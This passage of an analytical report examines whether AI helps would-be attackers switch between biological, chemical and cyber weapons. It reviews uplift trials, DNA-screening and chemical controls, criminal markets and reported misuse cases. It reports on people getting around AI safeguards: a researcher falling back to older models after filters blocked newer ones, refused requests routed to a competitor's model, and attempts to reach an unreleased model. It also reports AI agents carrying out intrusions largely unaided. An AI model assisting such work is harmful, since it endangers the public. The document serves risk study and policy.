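The bench result, the 4.16-fold result and the RAND trial with chatbots all come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The AISI test is current because a capability test needs no participants and each run takes hours or days, not weeks. Comparing the newest cyber results with the biology trials exaggerates the difference between the routes, because some of that difference reflects a year or more of progress in AI. But the two biology studies are about the same age, so the gap between bench and computer was real in 2025. It would take a new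 bench trial to show whether that gap has narrowed.

### Specialists outside their own field

Someone who switches routes is skilled in one field and a beginner in another. The trials mostly recruited beginners in every relevant field, so they are evidence about whether AI helps novices get started rather than whether it helps skilled attackers switch. Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people because experts can already plan an attack without AI, so including them would confuse existing ability with uplift. Their other reason is that companies' safety policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who previously posed no credible threat.

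That reasoning applies to experts working in their own field, but not to a chemist who doesn't know how to run a biological attack. The recruiters in that trial assigned people to the kind of weapon they already knew about, so chemistry students planned chemical attacks. A test of switching would have given some of them the biological scenario instead.

No published trial appears to have taken specialists from one route and measured how much AI helps them on another. Such a trial would need four groups: specialists outside their field and novices, each with and without AI. The quantity of interest is

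*D* = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

where *S* is the success rate of the specialists, *N* is that of the novices, and 1 and 0 mean with and without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raised microbiologists from 10 to 50 per cent on a network task and novices from 5 to 25 per cent. *D* would be 40 − 20 = 20 points, meaning that a scientific training makes AI more useful even in a foreign field. A negative *D* would mean that AI mostly replaces what the specialists would have brought with them.

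The programmers in the study by Zhang and colleagues come closest to real switchers, because they had one technical skill and were working in an unfamiliar science. Of the 57 participants, 47 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python, and the researchers gave them the long design and coding tasks in biology. But these tasks called for the skill they already had, and none involved a laboratory. A programmer who can design something with AI is still in the same position as the novices in the bench trial when it comes to making it.

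Half of the participants in that bench trial came from biological fields and a third from other sciences or engineering. Hong and colleagues checked whether previous experience of biology changed how much AI helped with growing cells and found no clear sign that it did. Nearly all the participants had little experience, so this result is weak evidence about how much AI would help a chemist who has spent ten years in laboratories.

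Trained people seem to benefit a lot from AI within their own discipline. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. AI raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5, in work with a biosecurity company, made a standard method for assembling DNA 79 times as efficient. The novices in the bench trial got wrong answers from AI on the same general kind of task. The goals and models were different, but experienced people can also recognise a bad suggestion, test several and keep the one that works.

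How much of that judgement carries over to another field is uncertain. In 2025 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked a small number of graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those with a chatbot did no better than those with a search engine. The same model produced correct reasoning when someone who already knew the subject guided it, so the biologists had access to the information but did not know how to get it. They were still working within biology, and a biologist asking an AI system about computer networks would have even less idea which answers to doubt.

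The cyber evidence on skill is mixed. In the RAND trial, novices gained more than technical people on the easiest attack, which fits the idea that AI evens out differences in skill. Competition results suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes data from 1,078 teams in a hacking contest, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled ones did worse. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a later contest used agents.

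The contest organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so stronger teams may have adopted it first. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Beginners gain most where basic knowledge is the obstacle, and experts gain most where somebody has to notice that the agent has gone wrong. Agents need this correction less often as they become able to do more unaided. By the time of the AISI test, a model could finish a hard task with nobody correcting it.

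AI has probably made switching easier mainly in one direction, towards cyber, as the invented two-route example assumed. A biologist or chemist who turns to cyber can have AI do most of the work and needs little from their old training. A hacker who turns to biology can have AI explain the work, but somebody still has to do it by hand, and the best available trial found that explanation alone did little for beginners in 2025.

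Moves between chemistry and biology are the hardest to judge. A chemist already has the general laboratory skills that the novices lacked, but is missing, in unknown proportions, knowledge that AI can explain and experience with living material. A trial could give chemists a harmless biological task, with and without a current model. It would be about as safe as the trial Hong and colleagues ran, and would give direct evidence on whether AI has narrowed the gap between these two routes, which are the closest pair.

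## Do materials, equipment and contacts still tie attackers to one route?

The novices in the bench trial by Hong and colleagues had a stocked laboratory from the first day. Besides knowledge, a real attacker would need to find a laboratory, controlled materials such as the organism, and perhaps a trusted associate, none of which AI provides. The switching model represents such requirements as a gate.

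This reply to the AI challenge works only if access is as specific to a route as expertise is, which is often the case. A virologist can work with dangerous viruses because an employer, a safety committee and several suppliers have agreed to it, and none of those permissions extends to nerve agents. Access is also easier to lose than skill, because a virologist who loses the job also loses the laboratory but keeps the training.

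### Pathogens and synthetic DNA

The oldest biological controls are laws covering the organisms themselves. American laboratories must register with the government before they hold anything on a list of "select agents", and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Many other countries have similar laws. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution also obliges every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state groups.

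Synthetic DNA came under control later. Companies make it to order, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls this step the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. To screen an order, a company compares it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and checks who the customer is. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the United States became the first country whose national government published screening guidance, in 2010. The guidance was voluntary but was meant to help companies comply with binding laws on select agents and exports.

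Several governments have since moved towards making screening compulsory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the American rules with those elsewhere. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (Nuclear Threat Initiative) and *AB 1864* (CalMatters, 2026) describe two newer American measures.

| Jurisdiction | Whom the rule binds | Status in late 2026 |
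| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| California | Makers and sellers of synthetic DNA and of machines that print it | Law, enacted in September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; guidance for sellers and users | Voluntary since October 2024 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 |
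| New Zealand | Private companies as well as public bodies | Stalled bill |

The federal policy replaces a 2024 framework that was already a condition of federal research funding, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The new version adds verification and penalties. Suppliers must use screening tools that a federal standards agency has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA may run a job only if a verified screening tool has authorised it. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a reason to watch their own staff.

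Two bills before Congress would make screening mandatory for every supplier of synthetic DNA. Such a law has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in June that negotiations on Europe's proposed law had not fully begun. American rules may affect foreign suppliers before a European law does. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers who want those customers have to screen too.

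Checks on customers probably tie attackers to a route more than checks on sequences do. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes British guidance under which suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order and, for some sequences, ask for proof of legal authority to have them. An AI system can't give a programmer a virologist's employer or professional record, though it can explain what virologists do. There seem to be no public figures on how many malicious orders screening has stopped, so the case for screening rests on how it works rather than on results.

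### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds 193 states. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one not on its lists. Its three lists, called schedules, set how closely governments must account for particular chemicals and open their plants to inspectors. The strictest schedule covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Members must also make the bans part of their own criminal law.

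Export controls also limit access to materials and equipment. The Australia Group, an informal association of more than 40 governments, agrees on lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment that need an export licence, and its members put those lists into national law.

Precursors are ingredients that can be used to make a weapon. European Union law restricts sales of certain explosives precursors to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions, and Britain requires members of the public to hold a licence for some explosives precursors and poisons. Much of this law is aimed at homemade bombs, so it hinders attackers who turn to explosives as well as those who pursue chemical weapons. This matters if attackers who are blocked from other weapons mostly turn to explosives.

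For 16 years, an American federal programme required companies with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to report them, plan their security and accept inspections. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the Senate did not take up the bill, and the authority expired on 28 July 2023, according to Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that it had still not been renewed three years later. CISA, which ran the programme, encourages plants to keep their security measures and offers voluntary help, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Plants still have their own security and must obey other safety laws, but the federal government can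 no longer enforce these standards.

Aum Shinrikyo bought its supplies easily, but a group that tried to repeat its chemical weapons programme today would face laws, reporting duties and suspicious suppliers that Aum did not. Japan banned making or possessing sarin only in April 1995, a month after the subway attack, and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that September.

The access needed for chemical and biological weapons overlaps somewhat, as do the skills. Premises, general equipment and experience with laboratory suppliers are useful for both. But permission to hold a listed pathogen does not help an attacker get a scheduled chemical, because different authorities grant the two permissions for different purposes.

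### Why cyberattacks have almost no gate

A cyberattack needs computers, an internet connection and usually some rented servers, all of which anyone can get from shops and hosting companies. No government could license them the way it licenses pathogens. Most countries punish unauthorised access to computers, and many require a licence to export intrusion software, but these laws mainly restrict conduct and specialised products. AI agents add little to the cost, since even the runs against the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network were cheap.

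Equipment becomes a barrier again when a cyberattack is meant to cause physical destruction. An attacker who wants to cause many deaths this way may need real industrial equipment to test the code on, as the builders of Stuxnet did. The near absence of a material barrier therefore applies most clearly to cyberattacks aimed at theft, extortion or disruption.

Access to materials and equipment is a bigger obstacle to switching from cyber to biology than to switching the other way. A hacker who turns to biology has to enter a heavily controlled supply chain without a track record in it, while a biologist who turns to cyber needs almost nothing that is controlled.

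### Contacts and trust

Suppliers, recruiters and criminals all want to know whom they are dealing with, and they mostly learn this within their own line of work. A laboratory supplier knows its regular customers by what they usually order. A distributor in a different trade would not know a microbiologist with twenty years of ordinary purchases, and would find the microbiologist's request unusual.

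Recruiters also draw on the people they know. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman collected biographies of 172 jihadist terrorists for a 2004 book and found that friendship had played a part in about two thirds of the cases where he could trace how they joined. Friends tend to share a background, so a group of chemistry graduates will know other chemists but may not know anyone skilled at breaking into computer networks.

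Criminals also can't take a cheating partner to court. The sociologist Diego Gambetta has described the substitutes they use, such as introductions from people both sides know, and knowledge of each other's crimes that would make betrayal risky. Jonathan Lusthaus, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on cybercrime, found that online offenders guard their nicknames carefully because their reputations are tied to them. A reputation earned among thieves of card data would not help an attacker win the trust of people with laboratory skills.

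This kind of trust is slow to rebuild because it comes from deals that went well, usually starting with small ones. Someone new to a trade also can't judge who is good at it. A microbiologist looking for a hacker might hire a fraud and not find out until the attack failed.

Every approach to a stranger also risks exposing the plan. If each person approached had a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of telling the police or being an informant, the chance of the plan staying secret would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, after five approaches and 35 per cent after ten. An attacker who finds the right specialist through an old friend on the first try avoids nearly all of this risk, but most such friends are in the attacker's old field.

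AI changes this mainly by making some associates unnecessary. An attacker who can delegate an intrusion to an AI agent doesn't have to find, vet and confide in a human intruder, and an attacker working alone has no accomplice who could reveal the plot. This weakens the argument that contacts limit switching to cyberattacks, an effect that training times alone wouldn't show. AI helps much less in the laboratory, where somebody still has to do the work. Somebody also has to agree to supply the laboratory, and an AI system can't vouch for its user to suppliers.

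Groups benefit more than individuals here, because a group that already has a laboratory and a supplier needs only the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone actors will gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure to put the same information to use.

### Buying help

An attacker who lacks a skill and can't recruit anyone who has it may be able to pay for the work. Cyberattacks have an established criminal market. Some sellers break into networks and sell the access. Others write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and lease it to affiliates for a share of the ransom. DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, worked this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the resale of stolen access was common before AI, and that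 AI has increased the scale and severity of this criminal business.

Software can serve many customers at almost no extra cost, which is one reason the market grew. If a tool costs $1 million to develop and 500 criminals use it, each needs to cover only $2,000. A seller can also deliver it without meeting the buyer. Most important, cybercrime is profitable, so thousands of people want these services every year for reasons unrelated to mass harm.

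None of this holds for biological weapons. Hardly anyone wants one, nobody has found a way to earn a steady income from them, and a physical product has to travel from maker to user. A specialist who agreed to help would have one customer and would risk life in prison. The nearest thing to a criminal market in laboratory skill is illegal drug manufacture, which exists because millions of people buy drugs. The people who run it have strong reasons to avoid a customer whose plans would make them a target for a state's security services.

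The same caution limits the cyber market. After the Colonial Pipeline attack caused fuel shortages, DarkSide announced that it only wanted money and would vet its affiliates' targets, and several criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. A buyer who openly wanted mass casualties would probably frighten off many sellers. Buyers without expertise are also easy to cheat. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft argued in 2009 that underground markets for stolen data had so many fraudulent sellers that outsiders mostly lost money. The market is therefore more useful to a blocked attacker who wants disruption and can judge what is on offer than to an inexpert one who wants deaths. An AI system could help inexpert buyers with some of that judgement.

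Contract laboratories run experiments for drug companies and universities that lack the staff or equipment. They are registered businesses with safety rules, professional reputations and trained employees who can recognise what they are working on. Clients have to identify themselves and explain the work, so an attacker who hired a laboratory would need less expertise but would have to be accepted as a client.

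### Paperwork

Procurement involves a lot of routine work, which AI does well. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude, its AI system, to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude searched for suppliers in several countries and drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. It also used browser automation to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merge the spreadsheets. Anthropic says this work would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk a lot of time.

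In this case, AI saved clerical labour. That reduces the work of switching weapons for an attacker who can already buy what they need, but it does not make those things easier to buy.

### Could a machine sell hands-on skill?

Laboratory automation is a more serious challenge to the argument, because it might replace the skill that AI advice is worst at supplying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes several demonstrations besides the chemistry systems mentioned earlier. BioMARS, which combines AI models with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people did by hand and could detect some errors in the procedure. In three other experiments, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Junior researchers also edited genes successfully by following plans made by another AI system, CRISPR-GPT.

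Most novices in the bench trial failed to combine three core tasks, and machines can already do two of them, growing cells and assembling DNA. But research teams demonstrated these separately, using robots they had and knew how to set up. A robot that handles one procedure well still needs someone to load it, maintain it and work out why a run has failed. Jefferson and colleagues raised the same problem about standardised biology.

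Whether automation lets outsiders buy skill they lack depends on who owns the machines. An attacker who bought a robotic laboratory would need money, premises and considerable engineering knowledge. One who rented time on someone else's would need much less skill, but would need the owner's permission. Remote "cloud laboratories" already run experiments for paying clients. As these laboratories become able to do more of the work, clients need to know less, and an attacker's success depends more on whether the owner accepts them as a client.

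That would change what ties an attacker to a route. A microbiologist keeps their skills wherever they work, but a customer can use a rented laboratory only while their account is open. Machines can also come with their own controls, as the American rule on DNA printers shows, and governments could ask for the same in automated laboratories. Laboratory training would matter far less than it does today for a programmer with a valid account, but better robots wouldn't help a programmer without one.

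### Which constraint is tighter

The tighter constraint is the one whose removal would make the most people capable of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 per cent of would-be attackers have the expertise for a route, 10 per cent can get the materials and equipment, and the two are independent. Then 0.06 × 0.10, or 0.6 per cent, have both. Removing the expertise barrier would raise that to 10 per cent, while removing the access barrier would raise it only to 6 per cent, so expertise is the tighter constraint in this example.

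If AI then raises the share with the skill to 50 per cent, 5 per cent have both. Removing the rest of the skill barrier would raise that only to 10 per cent, but removing the access barrier would raise it to 50. Access is now the tighter constraint, and the same controls stop 45 people in every hundred instead of about 5. In reality, skill and access tend to come together, because the job that teaches the skill usually provides the laboratory. Insiders are therefore more dangerous than the calculation implies, and people switching from another field are less dangerous.

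Access hardly limits cyberattackers, so expertise is the tighter constraint, though it is much looser than it was a year ago. For disruption and theft, the main remaining obstacle is the quality of the victim's defences. For large-scale physical destruction, knowledge of the target plant still matters, and equipment to test on may matter as much.

On the biological route, whether expertise or access is the tighter constraint depends on the attacker. For people without laboratory training, it was still expertise in mid-2025, since few participants in the bench trial completed the core work even with everything provided. A trained biologist is more likely to lack the organism, the premises or the permission. A chemist trying to switch falls between the two, probably closer to the biologist for ordinary laboratory work. As AI and robots improve, access should become the tighter constraint for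 more people, which would make DNA screening and control of pathogens more useful.

Access probably already limits large-scale chemical attacks more than expertise does, though the evidence is thin. Aum's main chemist found the work familiar, and AI did not improve the science of the chemical plans in the trial by Gupta and colleagues, which suggests that knowledge was not the main thing missing. Neither finding shows whether a biologist with a current AI system could do the chemist's work by hand. If that proved hard, expertise would limit switching on this route as well.

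## Have real attackers used AI to work outside their own expertise?

Until 2026, most public evidence about terrorists' use of AI concerned propaganda, because that is what they post online. In July 2026 a Cambridge researcher published interviews with former members of an armed group that had used AI in its attacks. Two months later Anthropic described people it had caught using its models to develop weapons or to do worrying biological research. Police and journalists have also reported AI use in several smaller plots.

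Evidence that AI helped someone switch weapons would have to show what the person could do beforehand, what the AI added, and that the person then attacked by a different route. Help alone isn't enough, because an experienced bomb maker can learn a lot from a chatbot without switching to another weapon.

### Boko Haram

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions, one aligned with Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, by their accounts, both factions used ordinary commercial AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks. They used them to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, design explosive devices, adjust tactics and work out why an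 attack had failed.

Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions then set up AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the AI unit, which asked an AI system and sent back advice. A former commander quoted in NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room.

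Boko Haram already knew how to kill large numbers of people. Premium Times reports in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the group's insurgency, now in its 17th year, has killed more than 35,000. According to NDTV, the group's AI units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb makers, so at least some of the people asking about explosives already worked with explosives.

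Former members thought AI had made them more effective. One said it had made their bombs more powerful. Another said the group used to send 200 fighters on a raid, of whom 60 might die, and had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. It is hard to know how much AI contributed to that change, because losing 60 people would lead most commanders to reconsider their tactics anyway.

Drones come closest to being a new capability. Juelich writes in her own article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Homeland Security News Wire), that AI played an important role when the group learned to use drones as weapons. This took some members outside their expertise. But drones that drop bombs still depend on someone making the bombs, which the group's own specialists could do, so the group was extending its existing route.

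The group liked to attack army bases on motorcycles, so government forces dug trenches around the bases. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that the fighters turned to a chatbot, which helped them learn to get motorcycles across. The episode resembles a blocked route on a small scale, and the fighters used AI to keep using their usual method rather than look for another.

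This is unsurprising under the switching condition, because AI can raise the value of a familiar weapon as well as an unfamiliar one. In the earlier invented example, the microbiologist preferred guns to a cyberattack unless AI supplied more than 37 units of the missing skill. If AI also raised the chance of success with guns from 80 to 90 per cent, it would have to supply more than 39 units for the microbiologist to prefer the cyberattack.

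Some former Boko Haram members told Juelich they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI has remained conventional. The Bulgarian report *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри* adds that Juelich's study documented no attempt to use chemical or biological weapons. Lack of skill is only one possible reason. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups with close local ties have to hold back because indiscriminate slaughter would alienate the communities that give them recruits and supplies. But Boko Haram has massacred many civilians, so this concern has plainly not restrained it much. A simpler explanation is that the group still had guns and bombs, so it had no need to switch weapons.

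The study has large gaps as evidence that AI made the group more capable. Juelich says that it cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, and that it records what former members believed. Premium Times found no forensic evidence or platform records in the 93-page report linking Boko Haram to the AI systems. Defectors may exaggerate, or may credit AI with what they learned from experience. On the other hand, ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024. If so, most of what they described relied on AI models far weaker than today's.

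Boko Haram's AI units may matter more for switching weapons than anything the group has done with them so far. A bomb maker's skill is of little use for another kind of weapon, but a team that knows how to question AI systems, check the answers and train commanders could do the same for any subject. HSToday notes that such a unit also outlasts any one member's knowledge. Boko Haram has therefore built a capability that would largely transfer to a different weapon, though the group would still have to find the materials and the people to make one.

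### Weapons engineers and working biologists

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the best example of AI replacing a specialist. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises the rocket. The group ran several copies at once, including one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code.

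The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but acknowledges seeing only part of the programme. A single failure is weak evidence about how much Claude helped, since experienced rocket engineers also have failed tests. In Homeland Security News Wire, Juelich identifies the group as the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen and has fired missiles at ships and at Israel for years.

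Guidance software is a different discipline from building rockets, so in one sense these people did use AI to work outside their own expertise. But they already had most of what their route required, and AI supplied the one skill they lacked. Anthropic says that across its weapons-development cases the actors had both access to the hardware and experience with it. A group without rockets would have gained very little from the same software.

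In one of the Russian cases, a small team of freelance programmers that did both civilian and military work used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and tested it in simulation and on real circuit boards. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team, eight did only ordinary freelance work. The drone project had a very different purpose from an ordinary freelance job but required much the same skill, so the programmers had little to learn to move into weapons. The other Russian case, the procurement manager mentioned earlier, involved buying goods rather than designing weapons.

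The five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They used Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and their research could have served either medicine or weapons. Two cases involved making viruses more dangerous or better adapted to mammals, one involved the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two involved venoms and toxins.

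The amount of help AI gave varied widely. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used older, weaker models because Anthropic's filters blocked such work on the better ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In the smallpox-family case, a newer model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application described access to a high-containment laboratory, so AI had done the writing for people who appeared to have one already.

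That application is still worrying because people who lack a laboratory can try to hire a contract laboratory. These laboratories ask clients to explain their work, and if AI can write a specialist's proposal in an hour, a sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that the client is a specialist.

The biologists had all trained in biology and stayed in it, so none of them is an example of switching. The cases show that some of the people who get most from AI are already past the barriers that stop novices, which agrees with Lentzos's remark that AI amplifies an organisation's existing expertise. The cases also concern possible state research, where the argument about stranded attackers was already weak.

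### Newcomers to cybercrime

In cybercrime, people have used AI to do things they apparently could not have done themselves. An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, described a British-based criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Without Claude's help, the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or the parts that hide the program from security software. Nothing in the case suggests that this person had previously tried a biological or chemical attack, so it is an example of AI helping someone enter cybercrime, not switch to it from another kind of attack. The capability can also spread, because buyers get a working tool without needing even the seller's level of knowledge.

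By summer 2026, according to Anthropic, the skill shown in an attack was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind it. In November 2025, the company had reported on a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work by itself. It had since found every type of attacker it investigated using AI in the same way, including criminals and political activists.

One French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and research institutes in Europe, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist also used Claude to build a search engine from tens of millions of stolen records, which let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters often gave an AI agent a stolen password and a general goal, and left it to work out how the victim's systems were arranged. In one intrusion,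 the agent went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The attacks now require little expertise, but it is less clear how far these people were working outside their own. Some were certainly not beginners. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic mostly has to judge its users' ability from what they type, and a skilled programmer who delegates everything to the AI may look like a novice. The attacks also used familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting software that the victims had not updated.

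The report describes one clear change of target. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies used much the same technique on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The attacker kept switching methods when blocked, but only within cybercrime, where nearly all the skill carried over.

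These crimes hurt many people through theft and exposure of private information, but they were not mass-casualty attacks and apparently were not meant to be. The closest any came to physical danger was when criminals inside an energy company's systems claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. AI has enabled newcomers to carry out cyberattacks that bring in money and cause disruption, but these cases do not show it helping anyone cause harm comparable to an epidemic.

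### Lone attackers and small cells

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. It identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, so the twelfth presumably comes from outside that period or those regions. Its first example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

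Four attacks in 2025 illustrate this kind of help. Police and prosecutors provided the details of the two American cases. The German broadcaster DW reported the use of AI in the Finnish case, and *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported it in the Indian case.

| Attack | Who carried it out | Reported use of AI | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, January | A serving Special Forces soldier | Questions about explosives | Vehicle bomb |
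| Palm Springs, May | A man whose accomplice supplied much of the material | Questions about explosives | Vehicle bomb |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May | A 16-year-old pupil | Help with writing a manifesto | Knife |
| Delhi, November | An al-Qaeda-aligned cell that included several doctors | Research on bombs | Vehicle bomb |

The Finnish pupil needed no technical help to use a knife. The American soldier had years of military training, though perhaps not in making bombs. In both American cases, the bomber was the only person who died. Neither case shows whether the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine.

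Some of the suspects in the Delhi attack, which killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort, had medical training. They used ChatGPT, among other sources, to learn about explosives, a subject outside their profession. The case fits the expectation that people who have some biological knowledge and want to kill will often prefer a bomb, although a doctor is not a weapons microbiologist and there is no public sign that the cell had first tried and failed to make a biological weapon. The cell also had a large stock of material, which a chatbot could not have provided. Indian police seized nearly three tonnes from the wider network.

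A list of plots in which police found that suspects had used a chatbot cannot show that chatbots helped the plots get further. Many people now ask AI everyday questions, so investigators should expect to find it in suspects' records, as they have long found web searches. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these plots with similar ones by people who did not use AI, and see which got further. *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри* reports that Luca Righetti and a colleague at GovAI, a research organisation, concluded in March 2026 that current models' contribution to the misuse of explosives was unclear but probably limited.

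### How well the sceptics' case has held up

Before Juelich's study appeared, many terrorism researchers thought that jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it mainly for propaganda. The sceptics among them argued that AI made familiar tasks quicker and cheaper, but that there was little evidence that it gave terrorists new abilities. In their view, terrorists usually innovate by finding new uses for cheap, reliable things already at hand.

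Sceptics can point to earlier false alarms. Politicians have warned about terrorist cyberattacks since at least 2009, yet researchers have not confidently attributed a destructive one to any terrorist organisation. Over the same period, terrorists have killed many people with knives and vehicles. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise a "technological determinism" that treats violent extremists as quick and skilful adopters of new technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

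The interviews from Nigeria are evidence against the sceptics' view of how quickly and extensively groups would adopt AI. By these accounts, a group in a remote and poor region was using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release, and later set up training and staff for them. But the interviews mostly support the sceptics' view of what groups use AI for. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University quoted by Modern Ghana, said the interviews agreed with his own work, which suggests that AI improves the capabilities groups already have and is less likely to produce new types of attack. Juelich told the Washington Examiner, in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that the focus on chemical and biological weapons overlooks groups' actual use of AI as an "operational assistant".

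However, whether AI gives attackers a new capability or only makes them more efficient depends on what they could already do. AI-written code that encrypts a victim's files saves time for an experienced programmer, but it gave a new capability to the ransomware seller, who apparently could not have written it alone. Evidence from experienced groups like Boko Haram will tend to show efficiency gains, because their members could already carry out attacks.

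Terrorists' preference for simple tools is a good reason to expect them to avoid pathogens, which are hard to handle even with excellent advice. But AI agents are making cyberattacks simple and cheap, so the same preference could eventually draw terrorists towards them. Terrorists may still hold back because most cyberattacks frighten people much less than a bomb does.

The sceptics are right about the published cases so far, except in cybercrime. Their prediction that the pattern will continue is less well supported, because the cases lag behind the technology. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case about copying the model itself, and most of the Nigerian accounts are from 2024 or earlier.

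### Would anyone have noticed a switch?

None of these cases shows an attacker who lost one route to mass harm and used AI to take up another, but nobody in them was in a position to do so. Boko Haram and the Yemeni engineers still had their weapons, the biologists still had their laboratories, and the ransomware seller had no earlier route that anyone knows of. So these cases, like the older history, don't show how many blocked attackers would switch.

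AI companies would also find it hard to detect an attacker switching weapons. Anthropic can observe only its own models, and several of the people it caught were also using others. One platform, which served dozens of life scientists, used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese military researcher ran a separate model on an internal network, where no AI company could monitor it, and the Yemeni engineers had built simulation tools that worked offline. Someone blocked in biology who turned to network intrusion might well open an account with a different company, where they would look like any other beginner.

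Investigators of an attack would also struggle to tell whether the attacker had switched from another field. When skill no longer distinguishes a state agency from an activist, it can't distinguish a career hacker from a former microbiologist either. Unless police identified the attacker and looked into their past, statistics would count a successful switch to cyber as an ordinary intrusion.

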